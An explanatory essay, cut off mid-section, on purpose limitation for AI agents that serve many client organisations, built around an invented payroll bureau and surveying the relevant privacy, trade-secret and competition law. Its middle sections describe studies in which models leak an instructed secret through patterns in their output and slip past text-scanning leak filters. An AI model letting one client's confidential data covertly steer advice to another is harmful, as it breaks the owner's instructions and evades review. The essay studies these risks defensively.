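# Purpose limitation for AI agents that handle data pooled from many clients

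## What purpose limitation means for an agent with many clients

Purpose limitation is the rule that anyone who holds data for someone else may use it only for the job the owner supplied it for, or for a purpose the law treats as compatible. An accountant who keeps the books of two competing shops follows this rule by not using either shop's figures to advise the other.

The rule is harder to keep when an AI agent does the accountant's work. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, reading data and calling software tools. The contractor that runs it often works for many client organisations, and one agent may be able to reach all their data. Software engineers call each client a "tenant"; EU law usually calls the client a "controller" and the contractor a "processor". Webber argues in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* that agents strain purpose limitation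 because they collect inputs from customer records, transaction logs, session history and the outputs of other tools, then recombine these inputs and act on them. Without tight design, an agent can easily use data for purposes that nobody announced when the data was collected.

Suppose a payroll bureau, which runs payroll for other organisations, has an agent that serves firms A and B, which compete for the same staff, and a hospital, C. Firm A wants to hire an engineer who now works for B, and asks the agent what salary to offer. The bureau's document store also holds B's payroll, which shows that B pays this engineer 61,000 a year. B supplied that figure only so that the bureau could pay the engineer.

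The bureau is invented, but real payroll and compensation companies do offer AI agents. The payroll provider ADP has opened a marketplace section for AI agents to more than 1.1 million client companies, according to PYMNTS's *Payroll Leads AI Shift in the Back Office*. Pave (2026), whose software helps companies benchmark pay and price jobs, has launched an agent that runs compensation workflows. Offering such an agent is not a sign of misuse.

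### How the agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models using tools in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), breaks the loop into three steps. The agent plans, acts and observes the outcome before starting again. The model does the planning. The surrounding software, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as database queries, and feeds the results back as new input.

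The context window holds all the input available to the model when it produces its next step: the contractor's standing instructions, the client's request, the results of earlier tool calls, and the model's own earlier output. The window holds a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's architecture lets every token in it influence every other. So once B's payroll line is in the window, nothing in the architecture prevents it from influencing the answer to A.

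Most of the bureau's data will not fit in the model's context window, so the agent has to fetch what it needs. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software called an orchestrator takes the user's question, queries a data store for relevant passages, adds them to the prompt and sends it to the model. More autonomous agents search for themselves. They keep references such as file paths and stored queries, and load the data only when a step needs it. Even these references carry information. Anthropic notes that file names, sizes and timestamps help an agent judge what a file is for and whether it matters. If an agent working for A lists a folder and sees a retention-bonus file for B's engineers, it has learned something about B without opening the file.

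Engineers have several ways to handle tasks too long for the context window. In compaction, the model summarises a nearly full window and continues in a new one that starts from the summary. The agent can also keep a long-term memory by writing notes to a file outside the window and reading them later, possibly on a different job. Or a lead agent can give parts of the work to sub-agents, each of which searches at length in its own window and returns a short summary. All of these techniques discard detail, which may include whose data it was. If a sub-agent reads B's payroll and reports "going rate about 61,000", the lead agent has B's figure but nothing to show that it came from B.

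The last place information can be stored is the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns input into output. Using the model for a task does not normally change them, but a contractor may train the model further on records of past jobs to make it better at the trade. Whatever the model learned from B's jobs is then still in its weights when it works for A. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory in language models, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) judge that external stores best support tracing where an item came from and deleting it, while memory inside the model, which includes the weights, supports these worst.

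### Where clients' data can meet

Clients' data mixes most directly in a single context window. If the agent finishes B's payroll run and takes up A's question in the same session, B's figures are still in the context. This pooling is short-lived unless a summary or note preserves the figures.

A shared document store lasts longer. Microsoft distinguishes stores that hold one client's data, stores that mix several clients' data, and stores of general material meant for everyone, such as basic medical information in a health-care system. In a mixed store, the query has to specify which client's records may be returned. Otherwise, a search for what this engineer should earn may well put B's payroll line near the top, because it is so relevant to the question.

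The agent's own notes can also pool data, even when nobody makes a mistake with a query. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a scientific research group. While one researcher runs crystallography experiments, the agent records the preferred methods and settings in a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the first researcher's unpublished direction. The agent had recorded what would improve its work but had no way to tell which parts were safe to share. A payroll agent pools data in the same way if it notes "engineers at this grade move for about 62,000" while working for B.

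Ordinary software faults can also expose one client's data to another. In 2025 the work-management company Asana discovered a bug in a feature that connected its service to AI tools. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, the bug had exposed customers' data to other users of the feature for about a month.

Caches need more care because the word covers two different things. A prompt cache, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes it, keeps the processed form of a prompt's opening, for five minutes by default, so that the next request with the same opening costs less and runs faster. When it works correctly, it adds nothing to what the model sees, since the new request already contains the text. A semantic cache stores finished answers. *MemBoost* (2026) describes a system that saves past questions with their answers and represents each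 question as an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together). When a new question is close enough to an old one, the system returns the old answer without running the model.

The danger is a false hit, a stored answer to a question that only looks the same. Suppose B's personnel manager asks on Monday what "our senior engineer" earns, and on Tuesday A's manager asks nearly the same question about A's own engineer. A shared cache could give A's manager B's figure, 61,000. Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, found that similarity is a poor guide to whether a stored answer suits a new conversation, because so much depends on what each party said earlier. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) traces such leaks to cache entries whose keys do not properly separate clients.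 It also describes a risk particular to agents, which may reuse the leaked data in later steps and pass it on through a tool.

Clients' data stays mixed longest in shared model weights. Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions* describes contractors that train a separate model for each client, others that tune a common base model on each client's data, and others that train one model on all clients' data and use it for everyone. When everyone uses the same model, B's past salaries can shape the advice A receives even though no one opens B's files during A's task.

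### Four things the agent could do with B's record

Suppose the agent comes across client B's payroll line while working on a request from client A. Reading the line is acquisition, and it is already a breach because A's request did not authorize the agent to look at what B pays. If the agent then tells A that B pays this engineer 61,000, that is disclosure.

Combination means merging one client's data with another's. The agent might average B's figure with A's and present the result as a market benchmark. With so few contributors, an average may hide very little. If A pays its engineer 55,000 and the agent reports an average of 58,000 across two firms, A can work out that the other firm pays 2 × 58,000 − 55,000 = 61,000.

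In the influence case, the agent recommends that A offer 62,000 because B pays 61,000, without mentioning B. A sees neither B's payroll figures nor a benchmark that includes them, but B's record has still changed the decision to the benefit of B's competitor.

These breaches often occur in sequence, but they don't have to. A faulty cache can disclose B's salary data to A even if no agent read B's payroll for A's task. Weights trained on B's history can influence an offer even if the agent acquired nothing from B that day.

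The same acts can be proper if the clients have agreed to them. Suppose A, B and C join a salary survey that the bureau runs, and each agrees to contribute its pay data in exchange for averages by job and grade. The agent can then read B's payroll, combine it with the others', and give A an average that affects what A offers. Microsoft applies the same condition to shared models, advising contractors to make sure that clients understand and agree when their data trains a model that serves others. But B's consent to a survey of engineers' pay doesn't allow the agent to look up the pay of an engineer A wants to hire and offer 1,000 more.

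### Why influence is the hardest to see

Disclosure is visible in the message to A. Acquisition may appear in an access log, and someone who doubts a benchmark can ask what went into it. Influence leaves only the recommended figure of 62,000, an ordinary salary that the agent could have reached from A's own pay bands without accessing B's data. The message to A would read the same either way. To tell whether B's data affected the recommendation, a reviewer would need to know what the agent would have recommended had B's record shown 75,000 instead. An access log can show that the agent opened the record, but not that the record made a difference, and it may show nothing if the figure came from an old note or the model's weights.

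No one is in a good position to complain, either. A got a good recommendation. B sees an employee leave for slightly better pay, which is common. The engineer may have lost the most, if A's own pay bands would have led to an offer of 68,000, but has no way of finding out.

An agent need not be scheming for this to happen. Language models show a version of anchoring, the human tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of it in estimates, negotiations and decisions, and reports that a model is more susceptible when it holds its own answer weakly. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested one model on questions it could be expected to know and questions it could not. A number planted in the prompt typically had no effect on general-knowledge questions, but on questions about invented quantities the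 model gave an answer very close to the planted number. The paper acknowledges that this may be sensible behaviour when the planted number is the only information available.

The engineer's salary is a case between these two. The model has no stored fact about what this person should earn, but it has A's pay bands, which should weaken the influence of B's figure. Unlike an arbitrary anchor, however, B's figure is probably the most useful single fact anyone could have in setting the offer.

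An agent told to keep the record to itself may still let it influence what it writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave language models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories and tried to pick the one that went with the word. No story contained the word, but the guesser beat chance for five of the seven models. For the other two it did reliably worse than chance, so reversing its picks would also reveal the word's influence. One model given "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument. When told to avoid every association, most of the models wrote conspicuously away from the word. A story written with "patience" as the secret word had a man throwing plates and speeding down a highway. Similarly, an agent that avoids offering A's candidate 61,000 because it saw that figure in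 B's payroll is still using B's payroll to set A's offer.

The effect has limits. Short jokes did not reveal the secret, largely because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. A salary recommendation is shorter than a joke, but it has no stock answer, and the secret in this case bears directly on the recommendation.

Leak filters look for confidential data in a message, so they miss data that influenced the message without appearing in it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, point out that the automated judges behind privacy benchmarks search only the text for the secret, whether word for word, in paraphrase or by clear implication. In their experiments, models that refused every direct request for a secret number could still reveal it through patterns in their answers to unrelated questions. That result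 depended on an instruction that named the value to protect, and some models leaked much less than others. The experiments also concern outsiders recovering a secret, which is a form of disclosure. But they show that an output can depend on data the text never mentions, which is all that influence requires. A filter that scans the message to A for B's name or for "61,000" will pass "offer 62,000", and one strict enough to block any figure near 61,000 would also block honest offers.

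Ordinary confidentiality rules have the same gap. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, observes that many contractual safeguards focus on who possesses information, who discloses it and how long they keep it, and barely cover what a system may learn from it. Brown's example is a manufacturer that gives a software vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records. The vendor strips out the names and uses the records to improve a product that it also sells to the manufacturer's rivals. The rivals never see a record, yet they get better at predicting failures. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak". A promise to delete the data when the contract ends does not solve the problem, because deleting the records does not necessarily remove what the system learned from them.

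## What the law lets a contractor do with client data

Brown's complaint was about contracts, which the parties can draft as loosely as they like. Statutes limit that freedom. Which statutes bind the payroll bureau depends on where it works and what kind of information is in B's record. The payroll line is personal data about the engineer, so privacy law covers it. It is also commercial information that B would rather keep from A, so trade-secret law is also relevant. Competition law may apply too, because A and B compete for staff.

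### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Processing means any operation on personal data, so loading B's payroll line into the agent's context window while it works for A counts as processing, even if the agent never mentions the figure to A.

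A new purpose is not automatically unlawful. Unless the person has consented or a suitable law authorises the change, Article 6(4) requires the controller to work out whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It lists five things to consider, and for B's payroll line they come out roughly like this:

- Any link between the two purposes. Paying the engineer and pricing a rival's job offer involve the same number and little else.
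- The context of collection, particularly the relationship between the person and the controller. The engineer dealt with B as an employee and had no reason to expect the figure to turn up in a negotiation with A.
- The nature of the data. Salary is not one of the GDPR's specially protected categories, but health and trade union membership are, and payroll records often show sick pay and union dues.
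- The possible consequences for the person. The engineer could get a lower offer than A's own pay bands would have produced.
- Any safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). These do little here, since A's question is about one identified person.

The list is open-ended and Article 6(4) gives no weights, so lawyers can argue about middling cases. This is not a middling case.

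Article 5(1)(b) treats further processing for statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose if the safeguards in Article 89(1) are in place. This exception might cover a salary survey with many contributors, but it would not cover the agent's two-firm "market benchmark". Recital 162, in the regulation's preamble, describes statistical results as aggregates that are not used to support decisions about a particular person, and A wants the benchmark to decide what to offer this engineer.

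B, as controller, decides whether a new use of the data is compatible with the original purpose. Article 28(3)(a) requires B's contract with the bureau, its processor, to provide that the bureau will process the data only on B's documented instructions, unless EU or national law obliges it to do otherwise. Article 29 puts the same limit directly on the bureau, and on anyone with access to the data who works under its authority. B could therefore decide that some kind of pay research is compatible with running a payroll and instruct the bureau to do it, but the bureau cannot make that decision for B, however strong the case for compatibility.

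The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives an example very close to the bureau in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). An employer hires a company to pay its staff and specifies whom to pay, how much, by what date and how long to keep the data. The payroll company may choose its own software and decide which of its own employees get access, but it may not use the data for its own purposes.

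A contractor's freedom to choose software lets it use an agent, within limits. The EDPB lets a processor decide "non-essential means", which are practical matters such as hardware, software and detailed security measures. The controller must decide the "essential means": which data to process, for how long, about whom, and who may have access. Replacing an old payroll program with an agent that reads B's files to run B's payroll is a choice of software. Letting that agent search B's files when A calls changes who benefits from access to them, and only B can agree to that.

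The EDPB also expects the bureau, as processor, to notify B directly of any such change to its data processing terms and to get B's approval. It does not accept a notice on the bureau's website as a substitute. If the bureau rents its model from an AI company that handles payroll data on its own servers, that company will usually be a further processor, for which the bureau needs B's written authorisation under Article 28(2).

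### When the contractor becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The EDPB gives the example of an invented marketing firm, MarketinZ. A client gives MarketinZ its customer database to advertise to those customers, under a contract that calls MarketinZ a processor. MarketinZ then decides to use the database to develop its own business as well. That decision makes it a controller for the added purpose, and the added processing infringes the GDPR.

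The roles depend on who in fact decides why and how to process the data, whatever the contract calls each party. By becoming a controller, the bureau would take on a controller's duties, such as having its own legal basis and telling the engineer what it was doing, but it would still have had no right to begin the processing.

MarketinZ made a decision, and so would a bureau that started selling "competitive offer" advice drawn from all its payrolls. The case is harder if nobody at the bureau decided anything and the agent, when asked what A should offer, searched the shared store and found B's file. The EDPB says that going beyond instructions makes a processor a controller when it "amounts to a decision determining the purposes and means". It also uses the dictionary sense of "purpose", an outcome that someone intends or that guides planned actions. The bureau could therefore argue that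 it intended no such outcome and that this was a security failure.

A regulator could answer that the test is factual, and that a firm which sets an agent to answer pay questions from a store of every client's payroll has in effect chosen what the agent will do with the data. That answer seems the better one if the bureau had seen this happen before and carried on. If it was a one-off, the question looks open. The bureau is in breach either way, because B never gave an instruction that covers A's question. The question matters mainly because it decides whether the bureau owes the engineer a controller's duties.

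If a human clerk looks up B's payroll to help a friend at A, the EDPB would treat the clerk as a separate controller for that lookup, although the employer may keep some responsibility if poor security allowed it. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be a controller, so responsibility stays with the organisations that build and run it.

A could have some responsibility too. According to the EDPB, an organisation can be a controller without ever seeing the data if it has a determining influence on the purpose and essential means of the processing. A manager who asks "what should we offer?" has no such influence over B's file, but one who asks "what does B pay this person?" comes much closer to having it.

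### California's line between improving a service and serving someone else

Under California law, a contractor is a "service provider" if it has a contract that meets the state's requirements. Section 7050(a)(3) of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations*, in the version in force since January 2026, lets a service provider use a client's personal information internally to build or improve the service it provides to that client, even if the contract does not mention this. The provider may do so only if it does not use the information to perform services for anyone else. The GDPR does not spell out this permission.

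The regulations explain the condition with two examples. An email marketing company that sends messages to a client's customer list may analyse how those customers respond, improve its service and offer the improved service to everyone, but it may not use the list to send emails for another business. A shipping company may use the addresses its clients supply, and its experience of delivering to them, to identify faulty addresses and improve its deliveries. It may not compile one client's addresses to advertise for another, or compile clients' addresses to sell to data brokers.

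On a natural reading, the regulations permit the company in the shipping example to let one client's data affect the service another client receives. For instance, the company could learn from one client's parcels that an address lacks a flat number, and deliver the next client's parcel to that address sooner as a result.

So the bureau may study how B's payroll runs go wrong and sell all its clients an agent that makes fewer mistakes, but it may not open B's payroll line to advise A. The two examples do not settle whether it may train the agent on every client's records. Suppose it does, and the agent's salary advice gets better for everyone because the model has learned what engineers earn. The bureau would call this an improved service, like the email company's. B could reply that the email company learned how people respond to emails, while this agent learned the very figures A is paying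 for. B's argument is stronger where the model can reproduce individual salaries or come close to them, because the improvement then consists largely of clients' data.

Section 7051 requires the contract to identify the specific business purpose for which the provider processes the data. A general reference to the whole agreement is not enough, so "to provide the services described in this contract" would fail, but "to calculate and pay the wages of B's employees" should pass. The contract must also prohibit the provider from combining the client's personal information with information from other sources, unless the law expressly permits it. An agent that averages B's payroll with A's would probably breach this prohibition, even if the average never leaves the bureau. A contractor without a compliant contract is not a service provider, so a client that gives it data may be selling or sharing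 that data under the law.

If hospital C, the bureau's third client, is a non-profit, these protections may not cover its staff's payroll data. The California act applies to "businesses", and the California Privacy Protection Agency notes that many non-profits and government bodies fall outside the definition.

### What a client may inspect

A client that suspects misuse has a right to audit the contractor. Article 28(3)(h) of the GDPR requires the processor to give the controller all the information needed to show that it complies with that article, and to allow audits and inspections by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints. The EDPB reads this together with the controller's duty to choose a reliable processor. It treats that duty as continuing after the contract is signed, so the controller should check the processor again at appropriate intervals.

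California's rules are more specific about checking. The contract must give the client the right to take reasonable steps to ensure the provider uses the data properly, which may include manual reviews, automated scans, and audits or technical tests at least once every twelve months. The client must also have the right to stop unauthorised use and have it put right.

A client that doesn't use these rights could lose a legal defence. A California business can defend itself against liability for its provider's misuse by showing that it had no reason to believe the provider intended to break the rules. Under section 7051(c), a business that never enforces its contract and never audits or tests the provider's systems might not be able to rely on that defence. B would therefore be unwise to sign the bureau's contract and never check whether the bureau complies with it.

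Shared agents are awkward to audit because most of the evidence that B's record affected A's offer is in the records of A's session, which contain A's confidential data. The bureau cannot simply give those records to B. The obvious solution is an independent auditor who reports conclusions without passing on the underlying data. Both regimes allow this, but neither specifies what the auditor should test to detect such influence.

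### Health records

Unusually, US health privacy law lets a contractor pool clients' records and specifies the permitted purposes. The rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply to hospitals, insurers and other "covered entities", and to contractors, called "business associates", that handle patient information for them. A business associate may generally use patient information only as its contract allows, and the contract generally cannot allow anything the covered entity itself could not do.

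"Data aggregation" is an exception to that second limit. The contract may permit the business associate to combine patient information from one covered entity with patient information from others for analyses that relate to those entities' health care operations, such as quality assessment and business planning. A contractor that handles records for hospitals C and D could therefore pool the records and tell each hospital how its readmission rate compares with the other's.

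The contract has to grant this permission, and the analysis has to serve the contributing hospitals' operations, so the permission does not cover a market study for a drug company. Permission to combine records for analysis also does not, by itself, allow the contractor to give C the records of D's patients. Within these limits, the purpose of combining the records is for C to change what it does because of what D's records show.

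None of this helps with the engineer. HIPAA's definition of protected health information excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer, so it doesn't cover even hospital C's payroll. The exception would matter to the bureau only if the bureau also handled C's patient records, for example to do its billing.

### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Much of the data clients supply is not personal. The equipment-failure records in Brown's example describe machines, so the GDPR does not apply to them. To protect such data, a client relies first on its contract, which should forbid disclosure and also limit *use* to the contracted service.

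Trade-secret law also protects client data, and it covers use. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Misappropriation includes acquiring the secret improperly, disclosing it, or using it without consent while knowing of a duty to limit its use. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) is similar, and expressly prohibits using a secret in breach of a contractual duty to limit its use.

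The American act does not define "use". The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a summary of the law that US courts often consult, interprets it broadly to include any exploitation of the secret that is likely to injure the owner or enrich the user, such as relying on it to speed up one's own research. An agent that relies on B's payroll to set A's offer would seem to fit.

A single salary is less certain to be a trade secret, because the engineer knows it and may well mention it to A in an interview. B's complete pay structure, with every grade and retention bonus, is much more likely to qualify, and an agent with B's payroll in its store can access all of it. B must also have taken reasonable measures to protect the information. It may struggle to show this if it gave its payroll, without any confidentiality terms, to a bureau it knew was pooling clients' files.

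### Competition law and the RealPage cases

The closest thing to a real test of influence is a lawsuit over rents. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued the company in a federal court in North Carolina. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and that the software used the pooled data to recommend rents to each of them. The alleged harm came from the data's effect on the recommendations and did not require any landlord to see a rival's figures.

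The RealPage settlement that the Justice Department announced in November 2025 treats two uses of competitors' non-public data differently. RealPage's software may no longer use such data when it calculates a rent, but RealPage may still train its models on data that is at least twelve months old. An equivalent rule for the bureau's agent would ban it from reading B's payroll during A's task but let it learn from payrolls at least a year old. The age limit reduces how much the model can reveal about the present market, but old data still affects the recommendations.

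Other RealPage cases continue. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November that a federal court had approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters. These resolve claims against landlords that used the software, according to Law360's *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals*. A group of states is still pursuing its case in North Carolina. RealPage argues that its federal settlement has left the states with nothing to litigate, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that they have asked the court to reject that argument. In the District of Columbia's separate suit, a judge has cancelled the jury trial set for 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. The federal and renter settlements bind only the parties that signed them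 and leave the legal theory largely untested.

Pooling clients' data seems to be what makes pricing software legally vulnerable. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software, and the challenge did not rest on the software sharing confidential data among the hotels. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, restricts certain anticompetitive uses of a "common pricing algorithm". Its definition of that term includes methods that use competitors' data to influence a price, and statutes rarely mention influence explicitly.

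Antitrust lawyers treat wages as prices. In January 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission warned employers that exchanging pay information can be illegal even if it passes through a third party or an algorithm. Still, a single answer to A about one engineer would make a weak case, because US law on price-fixing requires some kind of agreement, and B agreed only to have its staff paid.

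B's consent would cure the privacy and confidentiality problems between B and the bureau, but it would make the competition problem worse. If A, B and C all knowingly give their pay data to one agent and follow its recommendations, they look more like RealPage's landlords. Until 2023, US agencies offered a safe harbour for surveys that were run by a third party, used data more than three months old, and had at least five contributors, none of which made up more than a quarter of any statistic. A survey of A, B and C would not have qualified, because it would have had only three contributors.

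### What regulators have said about agents

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The risks it lists include organisations setting the purposes of processing too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents, agents processing more personal information than their instructions require, and difficulty telling who is controller and who is processor along the supply chain. Its examples of poor implementation include agents connected to databases they do not need for their tasks. A payroll agent that can search B's files while it works for A fits this description. The report presents these as early thoughts, so it is not guidance on how narrowly a contractor must define an agent's purpose.

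The Irish regulator has been firmer on the narrower question of training models on private communications. The Data Protection Commission's *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), issued on 4 December, covers agents that people connect to their email and private messages. Several technology companies had planned to train models on what those agents extracted. The regulator told them that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, and obtained their commitments not to do it. It was also concerned about people who write to an agent's user without knowing about the agent.

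The engineer is in a similar position, having never chosen the bureau's agent and probably never heard of it. But payroll records differ from private messages, and the Data Protection Commission did not address contractors that pool business clients' data. Its statement shows that an EU regulator will object to training as a purpose in its own right, but how far that objection would extend to a payroll bureau is unknown.

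Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, a 46-member body separate from the EU, come closest to addressing the influence problem. They interpret Convention 108+, the modernised version of a 1981 privacy treaty, and would create no new obligations. According to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026), the August draft warns that a system may have processed personal data even if none appears in its input or final output. An example of such an output is a recommendation of 62,000 that does not mention B.

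The draft also recommends keeping an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow, and limiting the agent's credentials to what its assigned task requires. It adds that calling a system an agent should not dilute the roles of controller and processor. The treaty's committee planned to adopt the guidelines at its November plenary, but no report of their adoption seems to have appeared by early December.

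### The pending change to the GDPR

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part of the package that postpones deadlines in the EU's AI Act is already in force, but the GDPR changes are not. One proposed article would let organisations rely on "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's existing legal bases, to process personal data for AI.

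In April, the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) proposed dropping that article, on the ground that regulators already accept legitimate interest for AI and the article would add nothing. It was back, as Article 88 bis, by the time the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the controller would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, who would keep their right to object. The privacy campaign group noyb, however, argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would generally prevail and that the supposed safeguards already exist in the GDPR.

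Neither reading would help the bureau much while it remains a processor. A legal basis belongs to a controller, and a legitimate interest in developing AI does not substitute for the instruction that B never gave. The change could help if the bureau became a controller by training on clients' records for its own purposes. It would then have a better argument that it had a legal basis, but not that it had been entitled to take the data. According to Cornelißen, the Council's text also keeps processors within the GDPR when they handle pseudonymised data, so the GDPR would still apply to the bureau if it replaced the engineer's name with a code.

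A less noticed proposal in the April note could affect the bureau more. It would extend Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, to processors as well as controllers. The bureau itself would then have to build its service to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose. If the proposal survives, it would be hard to defend an agent that can access every client's payroll. Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its position until February 2027. Any part of the text can change in the negotiations that follow.

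### Where the law is vague about influence

The table applies the present rules to B's payroll line. It assumes that B has agreed to nothing beyond payroll.

| Law | Does it cover B's payroll line? | The agent tells A "61,000" | The agent recommends 62,000 because of B's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, as the engineer's personal data | Breach, since B gave no such instruction | Breach if the agent read the record for A; unclear if the figure came from model weights |
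| California privacy law | Yes, if B is a covered business | Breach, as a use for another client | Breach if the agent used the record; unclear if it came from "improving" the service |
| HIPAA | No, it is an employment record | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Trade-secret law | Perhaps; B's full pay structure is a better candidate | Probably unlawful if the data is secret | Probably a "use", but B has to prove it |
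| US competition law | Possibly, as pay information shared between rivals | Risky if part of an exchange between employers | Weak case for one offer; stronger if rivals knowingly share a tool |

The laws are clearest when the agent opens B's file during A's task. Under the GDPR this is unauthorised processing, and nobody has to show that it changed the offer. Whether B's data influenced the offer becomes a separate legal question when the agent didn't open the file during the task but took the figure from an old note or from training. If an old note still identifies the engineer, it is personal data and the GDPR applies. A note containing only "engineers at this grade move for about 62,000" may not be personal data. The EU's regulators concluded jointly in December 2024 that whether a trained model still contains personal data depends on the case, particularly on how likely it is that someone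 could extract the data.

These laws also set no threshold for how much B's record must change A's offer before the bureau has "used" it, so it is unclear whether a change of 50 rather than 5,000 would count. California's examples suggest that some effects on other clients are acceptable but leave open how specific those effects may be. The sensible reading is probably that a contractor may use a general lesson from many clients but not a particular client's facts, though the two can't be cleanly separated in a model trained on three clients' payrolls.

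In a trade-secret suit, B would also have to show that the bureau used B's data, and its only evidence would be an ordinary-looking offer. The GDPR is more favorable to B. Article 5(2) makes a controller responsible for demonstrating that it complies with purpose limitation, and Article 28(3)(h) requires a processor to supply the information that demonstrates its own compliance. The bureau can produce its contracts, access rules and logs, but none of these laws specifies what evidence would be enough to show that B's record made no difference to A's offer.

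## Contextual integrity as a test of information flows

The statutes give little guidance on which effects of B's record on A's offer are acceptable. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, the test is whether information moves in the way that people in a given setting are entitled to expect. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) first used the theory to explain how surveillance can wrong people who are in plain view. Every setting has norms about who may learn what, and gathering or passing on information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. Nissenbaum's 2010 book describes the right to privacy as a right to "appropriate flow of personal information", not to secrecy or control (quoted in Bit by Bit's *Privacy*).

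Nissenbaum (2019) observes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that people do not ask their co-workers what they earn, yet everyone accepts that the tax authority must know. A salary is therefore neither private nor public in itself. B, the bureau and the tax office can all know that the engineer earns 61,000 without wronging anybody.

### The five parts of a flow

A flow is the movement of information from one party to another. Nissenbaum describes it by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. Consent is the best-known transmission principle. Others are "in confidence", "with notice" and "required by law". The theory identifies senders, recipients and subjects by role, such as doctor or patient, rather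 than by name.

An analysis that leaves out a parameter of an information flow can miss a change in that flow. People on a street can see the passers-by who see them, but they cannot see who is watching a street camera's recording. The transmission principle therefore no longer includes reciprocity. A camera owner who argues that any passer-by could see the people it films overlooks this change.

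Purpose has two roles in the theory. A setting's purposes, such as curing the sick, are the standard for judging its norms. The purpose of a particular flow is a condition on that flow, so it belongs in the transmission principle. For example, B sends its payroll to the bureau *only so that the bureau can pay B's staff*. *GoldCoin* (2024), which applies the theory to language models and privacy law, lists purpose among its key transmission principles, next to consent. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) considers chat records that AI companies refer to the police. If the police receive a record to prevent harm and prosecutors then use it to punish someone, the paper treats this change of purpose as a different flow that needs its own justification.

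The fit is imperfect. Malkin (2023) points out that the original theory has no separate variable for purpose, and *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) cautions that the legal concept of purpose does not map neatly onto the five parameters. Putting purpose in the transmission principle is still the simplest way to express purpose limitation in the theory's terms, and it works for the payroll bureau's ordinary flows:

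| | B's staff to B | B to the bureau | The bureau's agent to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The engineer, as an employee | B, as the employer | The agent, as A's adviser |
| Recipient | B, as the employer | The bureau, as B's payroll contractor | A, as a rival employer: **fails** |
| Subject | The engineer | The engineer | The engineer |
| Information type | Bank and tax details | Bank and tax details, and the salary of 61,000 | The salary of 61,000 |
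| Transmission principle | In confidence, so that B can pay the engineer | In confidence, on B's instructions, only to run B's payroll | At A's request, to price a job offer, without B's permission: **fails** |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Small changes to the third flow change the result. If the engineer tells A the figure in an interview, A learns the same thing from a different sender, and nobody objects. If A is instead negotiating to buy B, and B has told the bureau to open its payroll to A for that purpose, A is a proper recipient. But if the agent then gives A the figure to help A hire the engineer away, the flow violates only the transmission principle.

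Shortened versions of the test lose these distinctions. *Position* (2025), a review of how language-model research applies the theory, describes a study that kept only the information type, the actor and the use. In that format, "a payroll bureau collects salary data in order to advise on pay" could describe either the agreed salary survey or the advice to A.

### Where the norms come from and how to judge a new practice

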